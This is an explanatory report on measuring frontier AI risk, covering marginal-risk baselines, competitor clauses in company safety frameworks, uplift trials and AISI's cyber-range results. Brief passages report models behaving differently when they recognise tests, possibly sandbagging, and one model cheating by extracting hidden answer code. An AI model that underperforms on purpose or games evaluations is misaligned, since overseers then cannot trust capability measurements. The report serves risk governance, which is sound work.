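To know that the danger already exists, the developer must know what Osprey can do and how well its maker has protected it. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can find this out reliably, since companies struggle to assess even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards in May 2025, it was still working out whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. A competitor's published test results may be exaggerated or come from methods that don't allow comparison. Its safeguards are partly secret, and testers can't detect all of them by watching how the model behaves.

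The developer must then judge how much weakening its own filter would raise the total risk. If it has an 80% chance of being right about each of Osprey's abilities, Osprey's safeguards and the effect of weakening its own filter, and the errors are independent, it has only a 51% chance of being right about all three. The errors may also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure is tempted to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's.

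Companies can reduce this uncertainty by testing one another's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Open models are easier to test because anyone can download them. Developers also can't stop users from removing an open model's safeguards, so the claim that the danger already exists is easiest to defend when the competitor's model is open.

### Adding a second similar model

Weakening Heron 2's filter could raise the risk considerably even if Osprey is just as capable and has no filter. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a chemical attack, each with a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with either model. Only 30 of them know what Osprey can do and have the hardware to run it, but all 100 have Heron 2 on their phones. The expected number of successful attacks is 2.2 a year (30 × 0.05 + 70 × 0.01) while Heron 2's filter works and 5 a year (100 × 0.05) without it.

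The risk stays the same only if attackers know about the unprotected model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the last unlikely. They cite Jones and colleagues (2024) on how attackers can combine individually safe models, for example when one is better at planning an attack and another at writing the code for it.

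The argument is weaker for accidents, because the harm grows with the number of users. If bad medical advice from a chatbot kills one user in ten million a year, a second chatbot with 100 million new users adds ten deaths a year, regardless of the first. The argument is weaker still for loss of control. If two models each carry an independent 1% risk, their combined risk is almost 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped models might exchange code or strategies.

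### Who answers for the shared risk

Holding each developer responsible only for the risk it adds can leave most of an increase in risk unassigned when attackers could use any of several developers' models to cause the same harm. If Heron 2's developer withdrew its new model, the yearly risk in the table would fall by 1 in 10,000, because attackers could still use Osprey. If Osprey's maker withdrew its model instead, the risk wouldn't fall at all, because attackers could use Heron 2. If both companies withdrew everything they had released since 2023, the risk would fall by 28 in 10,000, but adding up the reductions from the separate withdrawals accounts for only 1 of those 28.

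Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each owner could argue that better precautions at their own mine would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable. An AI company that adopts a safeguard and then weakens it because of a competitor may be especially likely to be held liable, since it would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

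*marginal risk is bs*, a post from David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI, gives a cruder example. A laboratory has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic, and its managers learn that another laboratory is just as careless. This doesn't make their own conduct acceptable. But the example doesn't show that marginal risk is a bad metric, because both laboratories' conduct is unacceptable by that metric too. If their accidents are independent, the second laboratory raises the monthly risk from 1% to 1.99%. The asbestos case is a better objection because each owner's marginal contribution can be zero.

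The post also makes a numerical argument. With three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total, which would hardly turn an unacceptable risk of extinction into an acceptable one. A commenter replied with a counterexample. Each developer has an independent 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone and a 10% chance of making such a system safe. Only the first such system matters, because a safe one would prevent the rest from causing harm. With $n$ developers, the probability of catastrophe is

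$$0.9 \times (1 - 0.2^{n}).$$

| Developers | Probability of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer accounts for about a thirty-first of the total, not a third. The post's author conceded that the original figure was too naive and explained in an added footnote that a second fatal system changes nothing once the first has killed everyone, and that developers who use similar technology are likely to fail together. The author also noted that more developers might compete harder and take more risks. The original figure holds when the risks are small and independent. If each developer had a 1% chance of building a fatal system, the third would add almost exactly a third of the total.

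The commenter is right about the arithmetic, but the result counts against using marginal risk as a basis for limits. Each of the three developers can say that it adds only 2.88 percentage points, and these shares add up to 8.64 points out of 89.28. Each share is small only because the other two developers would probably cause the catastrophe anyway. Even then it is small only by comparison, since 2.88% of the world's population is about 236 million people.

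Another commenter objected that people who work at AI companies justify it by their belief that they are improving the odds, not by saying they add little harm. Under the same formula, if the third developer had a 50% chance of making its system safe, instead of 10%, the probability of catastrophe with three developers would be about 76%, ten points lower than with two. A careful developer's marginal risk can therefore be negative. But this argument supports keeping strict safeguards, because a developer that relaxes them to match its competitors gives up the advantage that justified its presence.

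All these calculations treat the competitors' behaviour as fixed. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the risk they expect from competitors, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to. The post similarly argues that companies ought to be agreeing not to build unacceptably dangerous systems, and the commenter accepted that the three-developer calculation leaves out the possibility of such an agreement.

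### Risk creep

A baseline that includes the latest models rises with every release. Suppose the best model available carries a 0.1% yearly risk of disaster, and a rule allows each new model to add up to 10% to the risk of the best one before it. After $n$ releases, the permitted risk is

$$r_n = 0.1\% \times 1.1^{\,n}.$$

Suppose the risk starts at 0.1% and each new model raises it by 10% relative to the previous model. The risk is about 1% after 24 releases and 9.7% after 48, which takes four years if the whole industry releases one such model a month. The 24th model adds only 0.09 percentage points compared with the 23rd, but by then the risk is almost 0.9 points above its starting level.

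A company can also avoid the rule by taking smaller steps. Four models in a row that each raised the risk by 10% would all pass, although a single model that raised it by the same total, 46%, would fail. The post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a limit on how fast a company may raise the risk would be harder to evade, although its author hadn't seen anyone propose one. Such a limit would still have to cover the whole industry, because ten companies that each add 1% a month together add about 10% a month.

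Koessler and colleagues recommend stating the allowance in absolute terms, which slows the increase in risk but doesn't stop it. If each release is allowed to add 0.01 percentage points, the risk after 24 releases is 0.34% instead of 1%.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this process "risk creep". The warning carries some weight because the Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The paper adds that one irresponsible company can shift the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open model release by the risk added since the last one. Nobody can withdraw a model that people have downloaded, so an open release may raise the baseline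 permanently.

The Frontier Model Forum describes an alternative, a fixed historical standard that a developer sets at a certain date, such as 2023, and never adjusts. In the example above, if no model may carry more than twice the original 0.1% risk, the seventh release passes at 0.195% and the eighth fails at 0.214%. The developer can't avoid the limit by increasing risk in smaller steps, because it measures each release from the same starting point.

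The Forum sees two problems with a fixed standard. A developer that keeps to it may fall behind less careful competitors, and the world changes for reasons unrelated to AI. If cheap laboratory equipment made chemical attacks easier in 2027, an analyst using the world of 2023 as the baseline would wrongly attribute the change to the new model. An analyst can avoid this second problem by comparing today's world with the same world if it had only the AI models of 2023. The wording of Anthropic's weapons threshold allows this reading. But the comparison becomes more hypothetical each year, as fewer people work without modern AI and it gets harder to observe what attackers could do without it.

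A company that keeps stricter safeguards than its competitors may lose business, but that doesn't make competitors' models a better baseline for measuring danger. If it relaxes its safeguards to stay in business, it can say so and still report how far the risk has risen since 2023. Alaga and Chen similarly recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

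### Competitor clauses in company policies

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly. The table covers four frameworks. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it gives the versions that Williams and colleagues quote.

| Company and version | What a competitor's model can change | Conditions |
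|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The safeguards required for a dangerous ability | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public notice, and safeguards stronger than the competitor's |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Whether Anthropic goes ahead despite high risk across the industry | Published analysis, and approval by the board and an oversight trust if the comparison plays a major role |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | The recommended security level | The model's abilities don't differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security |
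| Meta, February 2025 | Whether a model reaches the "critical" threshold at all | The disaster would not occur without this particular model |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the most explicit clause. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that a competitor has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and it must share information to support its claim that its own safeguards remain stronger. The requirement to remain stronger than the competitor still leaves room for a large reduction in safeguards. If Osprey's maker blocks 50% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could in principle go from blocking 99% to blocking 51%, and only the separate condition on overall risk would prevent this. OpenAI (2026) described the framework in May as still the foundation of its approach, and in August *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) applied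 the framework's cybersecurity threshold to a forthcoming model.

Anthropic's position has changed the most. Its first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless competitor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In the current policy, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the recommendations on its own.

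In return, Anthropic promises more disclosure. Its regular risk reports must assess the absolute risk from each threat after safeguards, and acknowledge significant absolute risks even where Anthropic's own contribution is small. If Anthropic relies on a marginal argument while the risk across the industry is high, it must also compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and promote regulation. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives the February 2026 rewrite qualified support, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. This is a fair defence of the disclosure, but disclosure doesn't limit how high the risk may go.

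Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of the whole set of protocols depended on whether others adopted similar ones. The September version dropped the sentence stating this condition but kept the provision on security. It still describes some safeguards as much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them.

Meta's definition has a logical flaw if read literally. If Heron 2 and Osprey could each enable the same attack, the attack would still be possible without Heron 2 because Osprey could enable it, and vice versa, so neither model would count as "critical". Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

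Microsoft and Amazon compare their models with tools that are already available. Microsoft includes open models among these tools. Amazon gives internet search as its example, though its wording might also cover other models.

According to Williams and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice appears to let developers compare their model with open models when deciding how well to secure it against theft and similar threats. It is less clear whether developers may also use competitors' models to justify weaker safety measures, such as filters. Treating the two differently makes sense because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download, while a filter on a popular service still stops people who don't know about the free model or can't run it.

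## Uplift, capability and compute as stand-ins for risk

The marginal risk of Heron 2 depended on a panel's estimates of how often chemical attacks would succeed with and without the model. A developer deciding next week whether to strengthen a filter rarely has such estimates, or much reason to trust them. But it knows how much computation went into its model, how the model scored on tests, and perhaps how much the model helped people in a trial. Developers and regulators use these measurements as proxies for risk.

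### From training compute to estimated risk

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, is the proxy furthest from harm. A common rule of thumb for estimating it is to multiply the number of learned parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. If Heron has 100 billion parameters and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The developer can calculate this before training starts.

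The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it. Heron falls just below this threshold, but training it on two trillion more tokens would put it above. An American executive order set a reporting threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

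A capability score, such as the share of virology questions a model answers correctly, is a closer stand-in for risk than compute because it measures what the model can do. Uplift is closer still because it measures how much better people do with the model than without it. A risk estimate also accounts for how many people would attempt an attack and how much harm they would cause.

Koessler and colleagues give compute, capability and risk separate functions, but they give none to uplift, which they mention only as part of some capability tests.

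| Measurement | What it leaves out | Function according to Koessler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | What the model learned | Initial filter for models that need more scrutiny |
| Capability score | Whether people could and would use the ability to do harm | Main trigger for stronger safeguards, including a pause |
| Measured uplift | The number of attackers and the harm they cause | None of its own |
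| Estimated risk | Nothing in principle, but the estimates are unreliable | Ideal basis for decisions, still too immature to rely on |

Measurements lower in the table are more relevant to risk but less reliable. Anyone can check a count of operations, but two expert panels' estimates of the same risk may differ by a factor of ten.

A developer that uses capability scores still has to decide which score should trigger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that was. This can make a threshold too strict, for example if the people who would misuse the capability have no access to the model.

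### Uplift as a ratio and as a difference

Suppose a share $p_0$ of people succeed at a task without a model and a share $p_1$ succeed with it. Uplift can mean either of two quantities:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{p_1}{p_0}, \qquad \text{difference} = p_1 - p_0.$$

The next table shows three cases with the same ratio. Its last column gives the approximate number of people a trial would need in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, at the usual 5% significance level.

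| Success without and with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 2 | 0.1 points | 1 | 23,500 |
| 6.6% and 13.2% | 2 | 6.6 points | 66 | 320 |
| 20% and 40% | 2 | 20 points | 200 | 80 |

A developer that reports only "twofold uplift" could be describing any of these rows. The last column also shows that the rare successes people worry about most are the hardest to study. Testing whether a model doubles a success rate of one in a thousand would require training 47,000 novices, which no laboratory can do.

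A ratio also has a ceiling. If 60% of people succeed without the model, the ratio can't exceed 1.67 even if everyone succeeds with it. Such a task would never trigger a safety policy that requires action at a ratio of 2.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of uplift in a biology laboratory ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone on five tasks that model how someone would build a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who graded the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

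The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, and the ratio is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If we treat the internet group's 6.6% as exact, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%.

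The AI group did better on some partial measures. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. It also got further at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Because so few people completed the harder tasks, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They did this after seeing the data, so the result is weaker evidence than the main outcome. The estimated ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

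That figure is for one task, and an attack requires several in a row. Three tasks with a ratio of 1.42 each would give a combined ratio of 2.9 if the gains compounded fully. The trial showed no sign that they did, since the ratio for the core sequence was only 1.32 in the same statistical model. Still, the upper limit of 2.62 for one task can't be used as an upper limit for a whole attack.

The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models could not turn an ordinary novice into a competent virologist. Of the 77 people with AI, 73 failed, even with a stocked laboratory and no safety classifiers. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would succeed. The trial also shows that a test of a model's knowledge can be a poor measure of the practical help it gives. The models often gave participants wrong DNA sequences, and both groups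 rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

The trial was too small to show that uplift was zero. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a true increase of one percentage point, even though that would mean one more success for every 100 people who tried.

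The trial also does not cover the attackers who may matter most. Its participants were novices who worked alone for four hours a day, and 40% of those with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine. A trained biologist might recognise the wrong DNA sequences and get more from the same models. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks, so the same novices would probably have done worse without that help. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because models have improved since.

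### Developers' own trials

Before its planning trials, Anthropic set a threshold for action at a ratio of 2. The ratios for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 were 1.82 and 1.97, both below the threshold, but trials that small can't distinguish a true ratio of 1.97 from one of 2.03. The ratio also compares scores on a written plan, so it depends on how the graders award points. If they gave everyone 20 more points for a list of materials, scores of 60 and 30 would become 80 and 50, and the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6 without any change in the plans.

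Developers have strengthened safeguards when they could not rule out a danger. According to Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic provisionally treated Claude Opus 4 as past its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI treated GPT-5 as "High" in biology without definitive evidence that it was. This is sensible because tests can easily miss a real effect. As a result, a company that announces a model has "reached" a threshold may be reporting its own doubts more than any measured uplift.

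The thresholds' wording also makes them hard to apply. OpenAI asks whether a model gives novices "meaningful" help compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed its lower weapons threshold. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that graders judged no single plan both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Judging individual plans gives a closer measure of the danger than an average ratio does, because an attacker needs only one plan that works.

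### A simulated network attack as a risk indicator

For cyber attacks, researchers can let a model attempt the whole attack and count its successes, so the result could serve as a key risk indicator. Anterola and colleagues take three requirements for such an indicator from Murray and colleagues: the best models must still be some way from a perfect score, other researchers must be able to replicate the results, and the test must measure something that directly affects the risk.

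They judged that the simulated break-in behind their dollar estimates, called "The Last Ones", came closest, although it still lacked independent replication. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built it as a company network of about 20 computers. A model starts inside the network without a password and, to take control, must complete 32 steps, such as stealing passwords and moving from one computer to another. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

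In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported the first complete attacks, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed 2 of 10 according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and 3 of 10 according to AISI's May report. Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that anyone can download, completed 1 of 10 in July, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

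| Model | Complete attacks | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5, May report | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

These tests leave out much of what protects a real company. The network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The American models also ran without the safeguards that ordinary users face, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A 60% success rate in the simulation therefore does not estimate how often criminals would succeed with the commercial product.

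AISI has since built harder networks. In December 2026, it reported results for one called "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The models received only the objective and worked out new techniques during the runs. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

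Again, nobody was defending the network, and a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The results do show that a good indicator can go out of date quickly.

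### When an indicator stops working

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had completed all six of AISI's longest separate hacking tasks, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, on every attempt. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test requires, if at all. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy test, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. At that pace, a policy threshold tied to a particular test may work for only a few months.

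A score also depends on how many tokens the testers let the model use. They allowed 100 million per attempt on The Last Ones. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails ten times at 100 million tokens might therefore succeed at a billion. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85. If a gang hoped to extort $200,000 from a small firm, that sum would pay for more than 2,000 such runs.

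Training compute does not capture this, because it counts only the operations used to build the model, not those used to run it. It is also a poor guide to changes between versions. Both versions of Mythos Preview would have been far above any legal compute threshold, however much they differed in their ability to attack a network.

With only ten attempts, luck has a large influence on the scores. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate of 45% (the average of their results), a gap of three or more successes would still appear in about 26% of such comparisons. The scores from The Last Ones would not establish a real improvement by themselves, but other evidence supports one, since the newer version was also the first model to complete another of AISI's simulated networks.

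Anterola and colleagues want to strengthen safeguards when the lower end of the confidence interval for complete attacks is above zero. They chose this rule so that the decision wouldn't depend on a single chance result. With their method, however, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds once, so a single success is still enough to trigger the rule, and Kimi K3 would trigger it.

This is defensible, because one genuine success proves the model can do the task. The greater weakness is that a dangerous model may pass. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8% chance of failing all fifty. A developer that wants to avoid the threshold therefore has a reason to run fewer attempts, unless someone else sets the number in advance.

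More attempts don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. If it holds back in every trial, a thousand trials will give a precise but wrong answer. Anterola and colleagues note that developers' recent reports describe models that increasingly recognise tests and behave differently as a result. Claude Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful than its predecessor in Anthropic's biology trials, and it may have held back.

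Models can also score too well by cheating. METR (2026), a research non-profit, estimated how long a software task would take a human if GPT-5.6 Sol had a 50% chance of completing it. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The model cheated in part by extracting hidden code that described the expected answer. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating would have removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, so METR had no neutral way to score those attempts.

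### Abilities or outcomes: two cyber thresholds

A developer also has to decide what a good score means for its policy. Under OpenAI's April 2025 threshold, a model's cyber abilities are "High" if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 threshold is based on outcomes instead. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI.

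Suppose Heron 2 can break into reasonably hardened networks without help, but companies use similar models to find and fix the same security flaws first. Heron 2 would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Google DeepMind's. Now suppose instead that Heron 2 can't automate an attack but helps thousands of skilled criminals work somewhat faster. The added harm might be severe enough to reach Google DeepMind's threshold, even though tests of autonomous hacking didn't detect it.

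Google DeepMind's wording is closer to what society cares about, and it doesn't restrict an ability that causes no harm. But to apply it, the company must estimate how many attackers would use the model and how well defenders would respond. Because the policy puts no number on either the help or the harm, optimistic assumptions could keep almost any model below the threshold. OpenAI's threshold has vague terms too, such as "reasonably hardened", but outsiders can test much of it before release by giving the model a network to attack. OpenAI's threshold is therefore the better trigger for safeguards while estimates of harm remain uncertain.

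A threshold of either kind has an effect only if the company has adopted it. In April 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started a restricted-access programme. Mythos Preview scored at least as well on The Last Ones, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Anthropic still treated the model as dangerous and launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes. The policy did not require this response, and an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

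OpenAI's highest level, "Critical", includes models that devise and carry out new attack strategies against hardened targets when given only a general goal. The runs on Zero Energy came close to this description, and would meet it if a target can count as hardened without defenders.

### Measuring the pace of AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues found no path to harm they could model, so they proposed a threshold for the speed of progress. Faster progress leaves less time to test new models and prepare defences, whatever the eventual harm.

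Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026, applies a two-part test. The test is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI abilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and if it is plausible that automated research is a substantial cause. Twice the rate means two years of progress in one. If computing power and the efficiency of training methods each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would have to deliver two years' gain, which is 81-fold. A developer whose researchers become twice as productive has not necessarily reached this rate.

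OpenAI's threshold is a fivefold speed-up compared with 2024, sustained for several months. If "several" means three, the two companies require the same total gain. A year at double speed yields 24 months of progress instead of 12, and three months at five times the normal speed yield 15 months instead of 3, so both add 12 months.

Anterola and colleagues adopt the fivefold version as a minimum for all companies. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and compare a new model with an earlier one from the same company:

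$$r = \frac{C_{\text{new}} - C_{\text{old}}}{t_{\text{new}} - t_{\text{old}}},$$

where $C$ is a model's score and $t$ its release date. A company crosses the threshold if $r$ is at least five times its earlier trend over a period of at least three months.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 on Anthropic's version of the index in November 2025, and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026. That is a gain of 16 points in 134 days, or 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend, taken from two Claude models about a year apart, was 16.4 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, well below five times.

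The pace is more than double the trend, but it had lasted only 134 days. In that time Anthropic gained about 220 days of progress beyond the trend, less than the extra year that a full year at double speed would bring. If the pace had continued, the gain would have reached a year in early July 2026. Even then, Anthropic's test would require a plausible link to automated research, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips or hiring more people.

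The fivefold minimum would miss a company that advanced at four times the trend for two years, even though the company would gain six extra years of progress. A threshold for total progress beyond the trend would catch both a short burst and a longer, slower acceleration. It would need a fixed historical trend, as Anterola and colleagues recommend for their own version.

Another weakness is that the measured rate depends on release dates. If Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview for another 134 days, the rate would have halved, even though its researchers would already have had the model. The measurement also lags by design, because it shows how fast a company progressed before the new model existed, while the concern is how much faster the company will progress once that model helps to build the next one.

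## Attackers who adapt

Unlike a river behind a levee, a hacker searches for the weakest point in a network and tries another if someone fixes it. Norman Rasmussen, who led the Reactor Safety Study, had assumed that failures are basically random, but in 1976 he cautioned that this assumption was "surely not valid" for deliberate human action. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) repeats his warning.

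The probability of an attack depends on what attackers want, what they know and which defences they expect to meet. If banks improve their security, criminals may well turn to hospitals, whereas reinforcing a valve does not make the pump next to it fail more often.

### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has based much of its risk analysis on the formula

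$$\text{Risk} = T \times V \times C.$$

The threat $T$ is the probability that someone attempts an attack, the vulnerability $V$ is the probability that the attempt succeeds, and the consequence $C$ is the harm if it does. Their product is the expected-harm formula for one pathway, with a probability of attack in place of a number of attempts. If an attack has a 10% chance of being attempted each year and a 30% chance of succeeding, and a successful attack would cost $100 million, the risk is $3 million a year.

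The formula works well for floods, where $T$ is how often the river reaches a given flow, $V$ is the chance that the levee fails, and $C$ is the damage. The National Research Council traced this use to nineteenth-century forecasts for the Thames and rated DHS's models of natural hazards as near the state of the art. But it called the same formula "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

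Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between its factors, relies on subjective and ambiguous inputs, and produces scores that do not show how to divide a budget among defences. Cox also argues that the resulting risks cannot simply be added. For example, if either of two power lines can supply a city, each line has a risk of zero because losing it alone does no harm, but an attack on both causes a blackout.

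A correlation between threat and vulnerability can make the formula just as wrong. Suppose hospital X has no security staff in half of all months, and a gang attacks it once in each of those months and always succeeds. The average threat is 0.5 attacks a month and the average vulnerability is 0.5, so the formula gives 0.25 successful attacks a month, half the true number. At hospital Y, attacks come at random in 60% of months and succeed 60% of the time, so the formula gives 0.36. It therefore ranks Y as more dangerous, although X suffers more successful attacks.

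Conditional probabilities can fix this example, as they can for the steps of an attack, because hospital X's vulnerability is 1 in the months when the gang attacks. The Council accepts that this fix works in principle, but the fix doesn't show how the gang would respond if X hired more staff. The gang might change its timing or move to Y.

### A safeguard on one of two routes

Suppose an attacker has two routes to the same harm. The first succeeds 30% of the time and the second 20%. A developer can add a safeguard that cuts the first to 5%. An analyst who assumes attackers always split evenly between the routes predicts the overall chance of success will fall from 25% to 12.5%. But an attacker who always picks the better route will switch to the second, so the chance of success will fall from 30% to 20%.

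The analyst expects the safeguard to halve the risk, but it removes only a third. With one attempt a year and a loss of $100 million per success, the predicted benefit is $12.5 million a year and the actual benefit is $10 million. If the safeguard costs $11 million a year, the analyst will wrongly recommend it.

The error grows if an analyst replaces the even split with data on past attacks. All past attacks used the first route, so the analyst would predict a fall from 30% to 5%, worth $25 million a year.

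The next table adds a second safeguard, which cuts the second route to 5%.

| Safeguards | Chance of success, even split | Chance of success, better route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 30% |
| First route only | 12.5% | 20% |
| Second route only | 17.5% | 30% |
| Both routes | 5% | 5% |

If the attacker picks the better route, the second safeguard is worth nothing by itself but $15 million a year once the first is in place. The even-split calculation gives $7.5 million in both cases. A developer that tests safeguards one at a time could therefore reject the second one, even though the pair is worth more than the calculated amount.

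These figures are for an attacker who knows the new odds and will attack regardless. An attacker who had not heard of the first safeguard would keep using the first route and succeed only 5% of the time, at least until the failures became obvious. One who refused to act on odds below 25% would give up, and the risk would fall to zero. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, note that this kind of deterrence plays no role in analyzing safety systems but matters a great deal in security.

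Attackers also care about cost. If an attack costs $50,000 and offers a 10% chance of a $200,000 ransom, it loses money on average. If an AI model cuts the cost to $5,000, the attack becomes profitable even though it succeeds no more often. A test that measures only success rates would not detect this change. The AI company Magic instead defines its cyber threshold as a tenfold reduction in the cost of attacks, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

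### What attackers can find out

In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker must choose between plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, and plan B, which has a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded and the defender had not prepared. The defender can prepare heavily for one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly for both, which cuts either death toll to 200,000.

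If the attacker cannot find out in advance whether B would work, preparing for B looks best, because B is the attacker's better bet. If the attacker can find out, they would try A if B would not work, and there is a 40% chance of that. The table gives the resulting expected deaths, assuming that an attacker who finds that both plans would work chooses A.

| What the attacker can test in advance | Prepare for B only | Prepare for both |
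|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who does not know which row applies cannot give one correct probability that the attacker will choose A. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the defence with the least bad worst case, which here means preparing for both. If the attacker turns out to be unable to test anything, preparing for both leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the best defence for that case.

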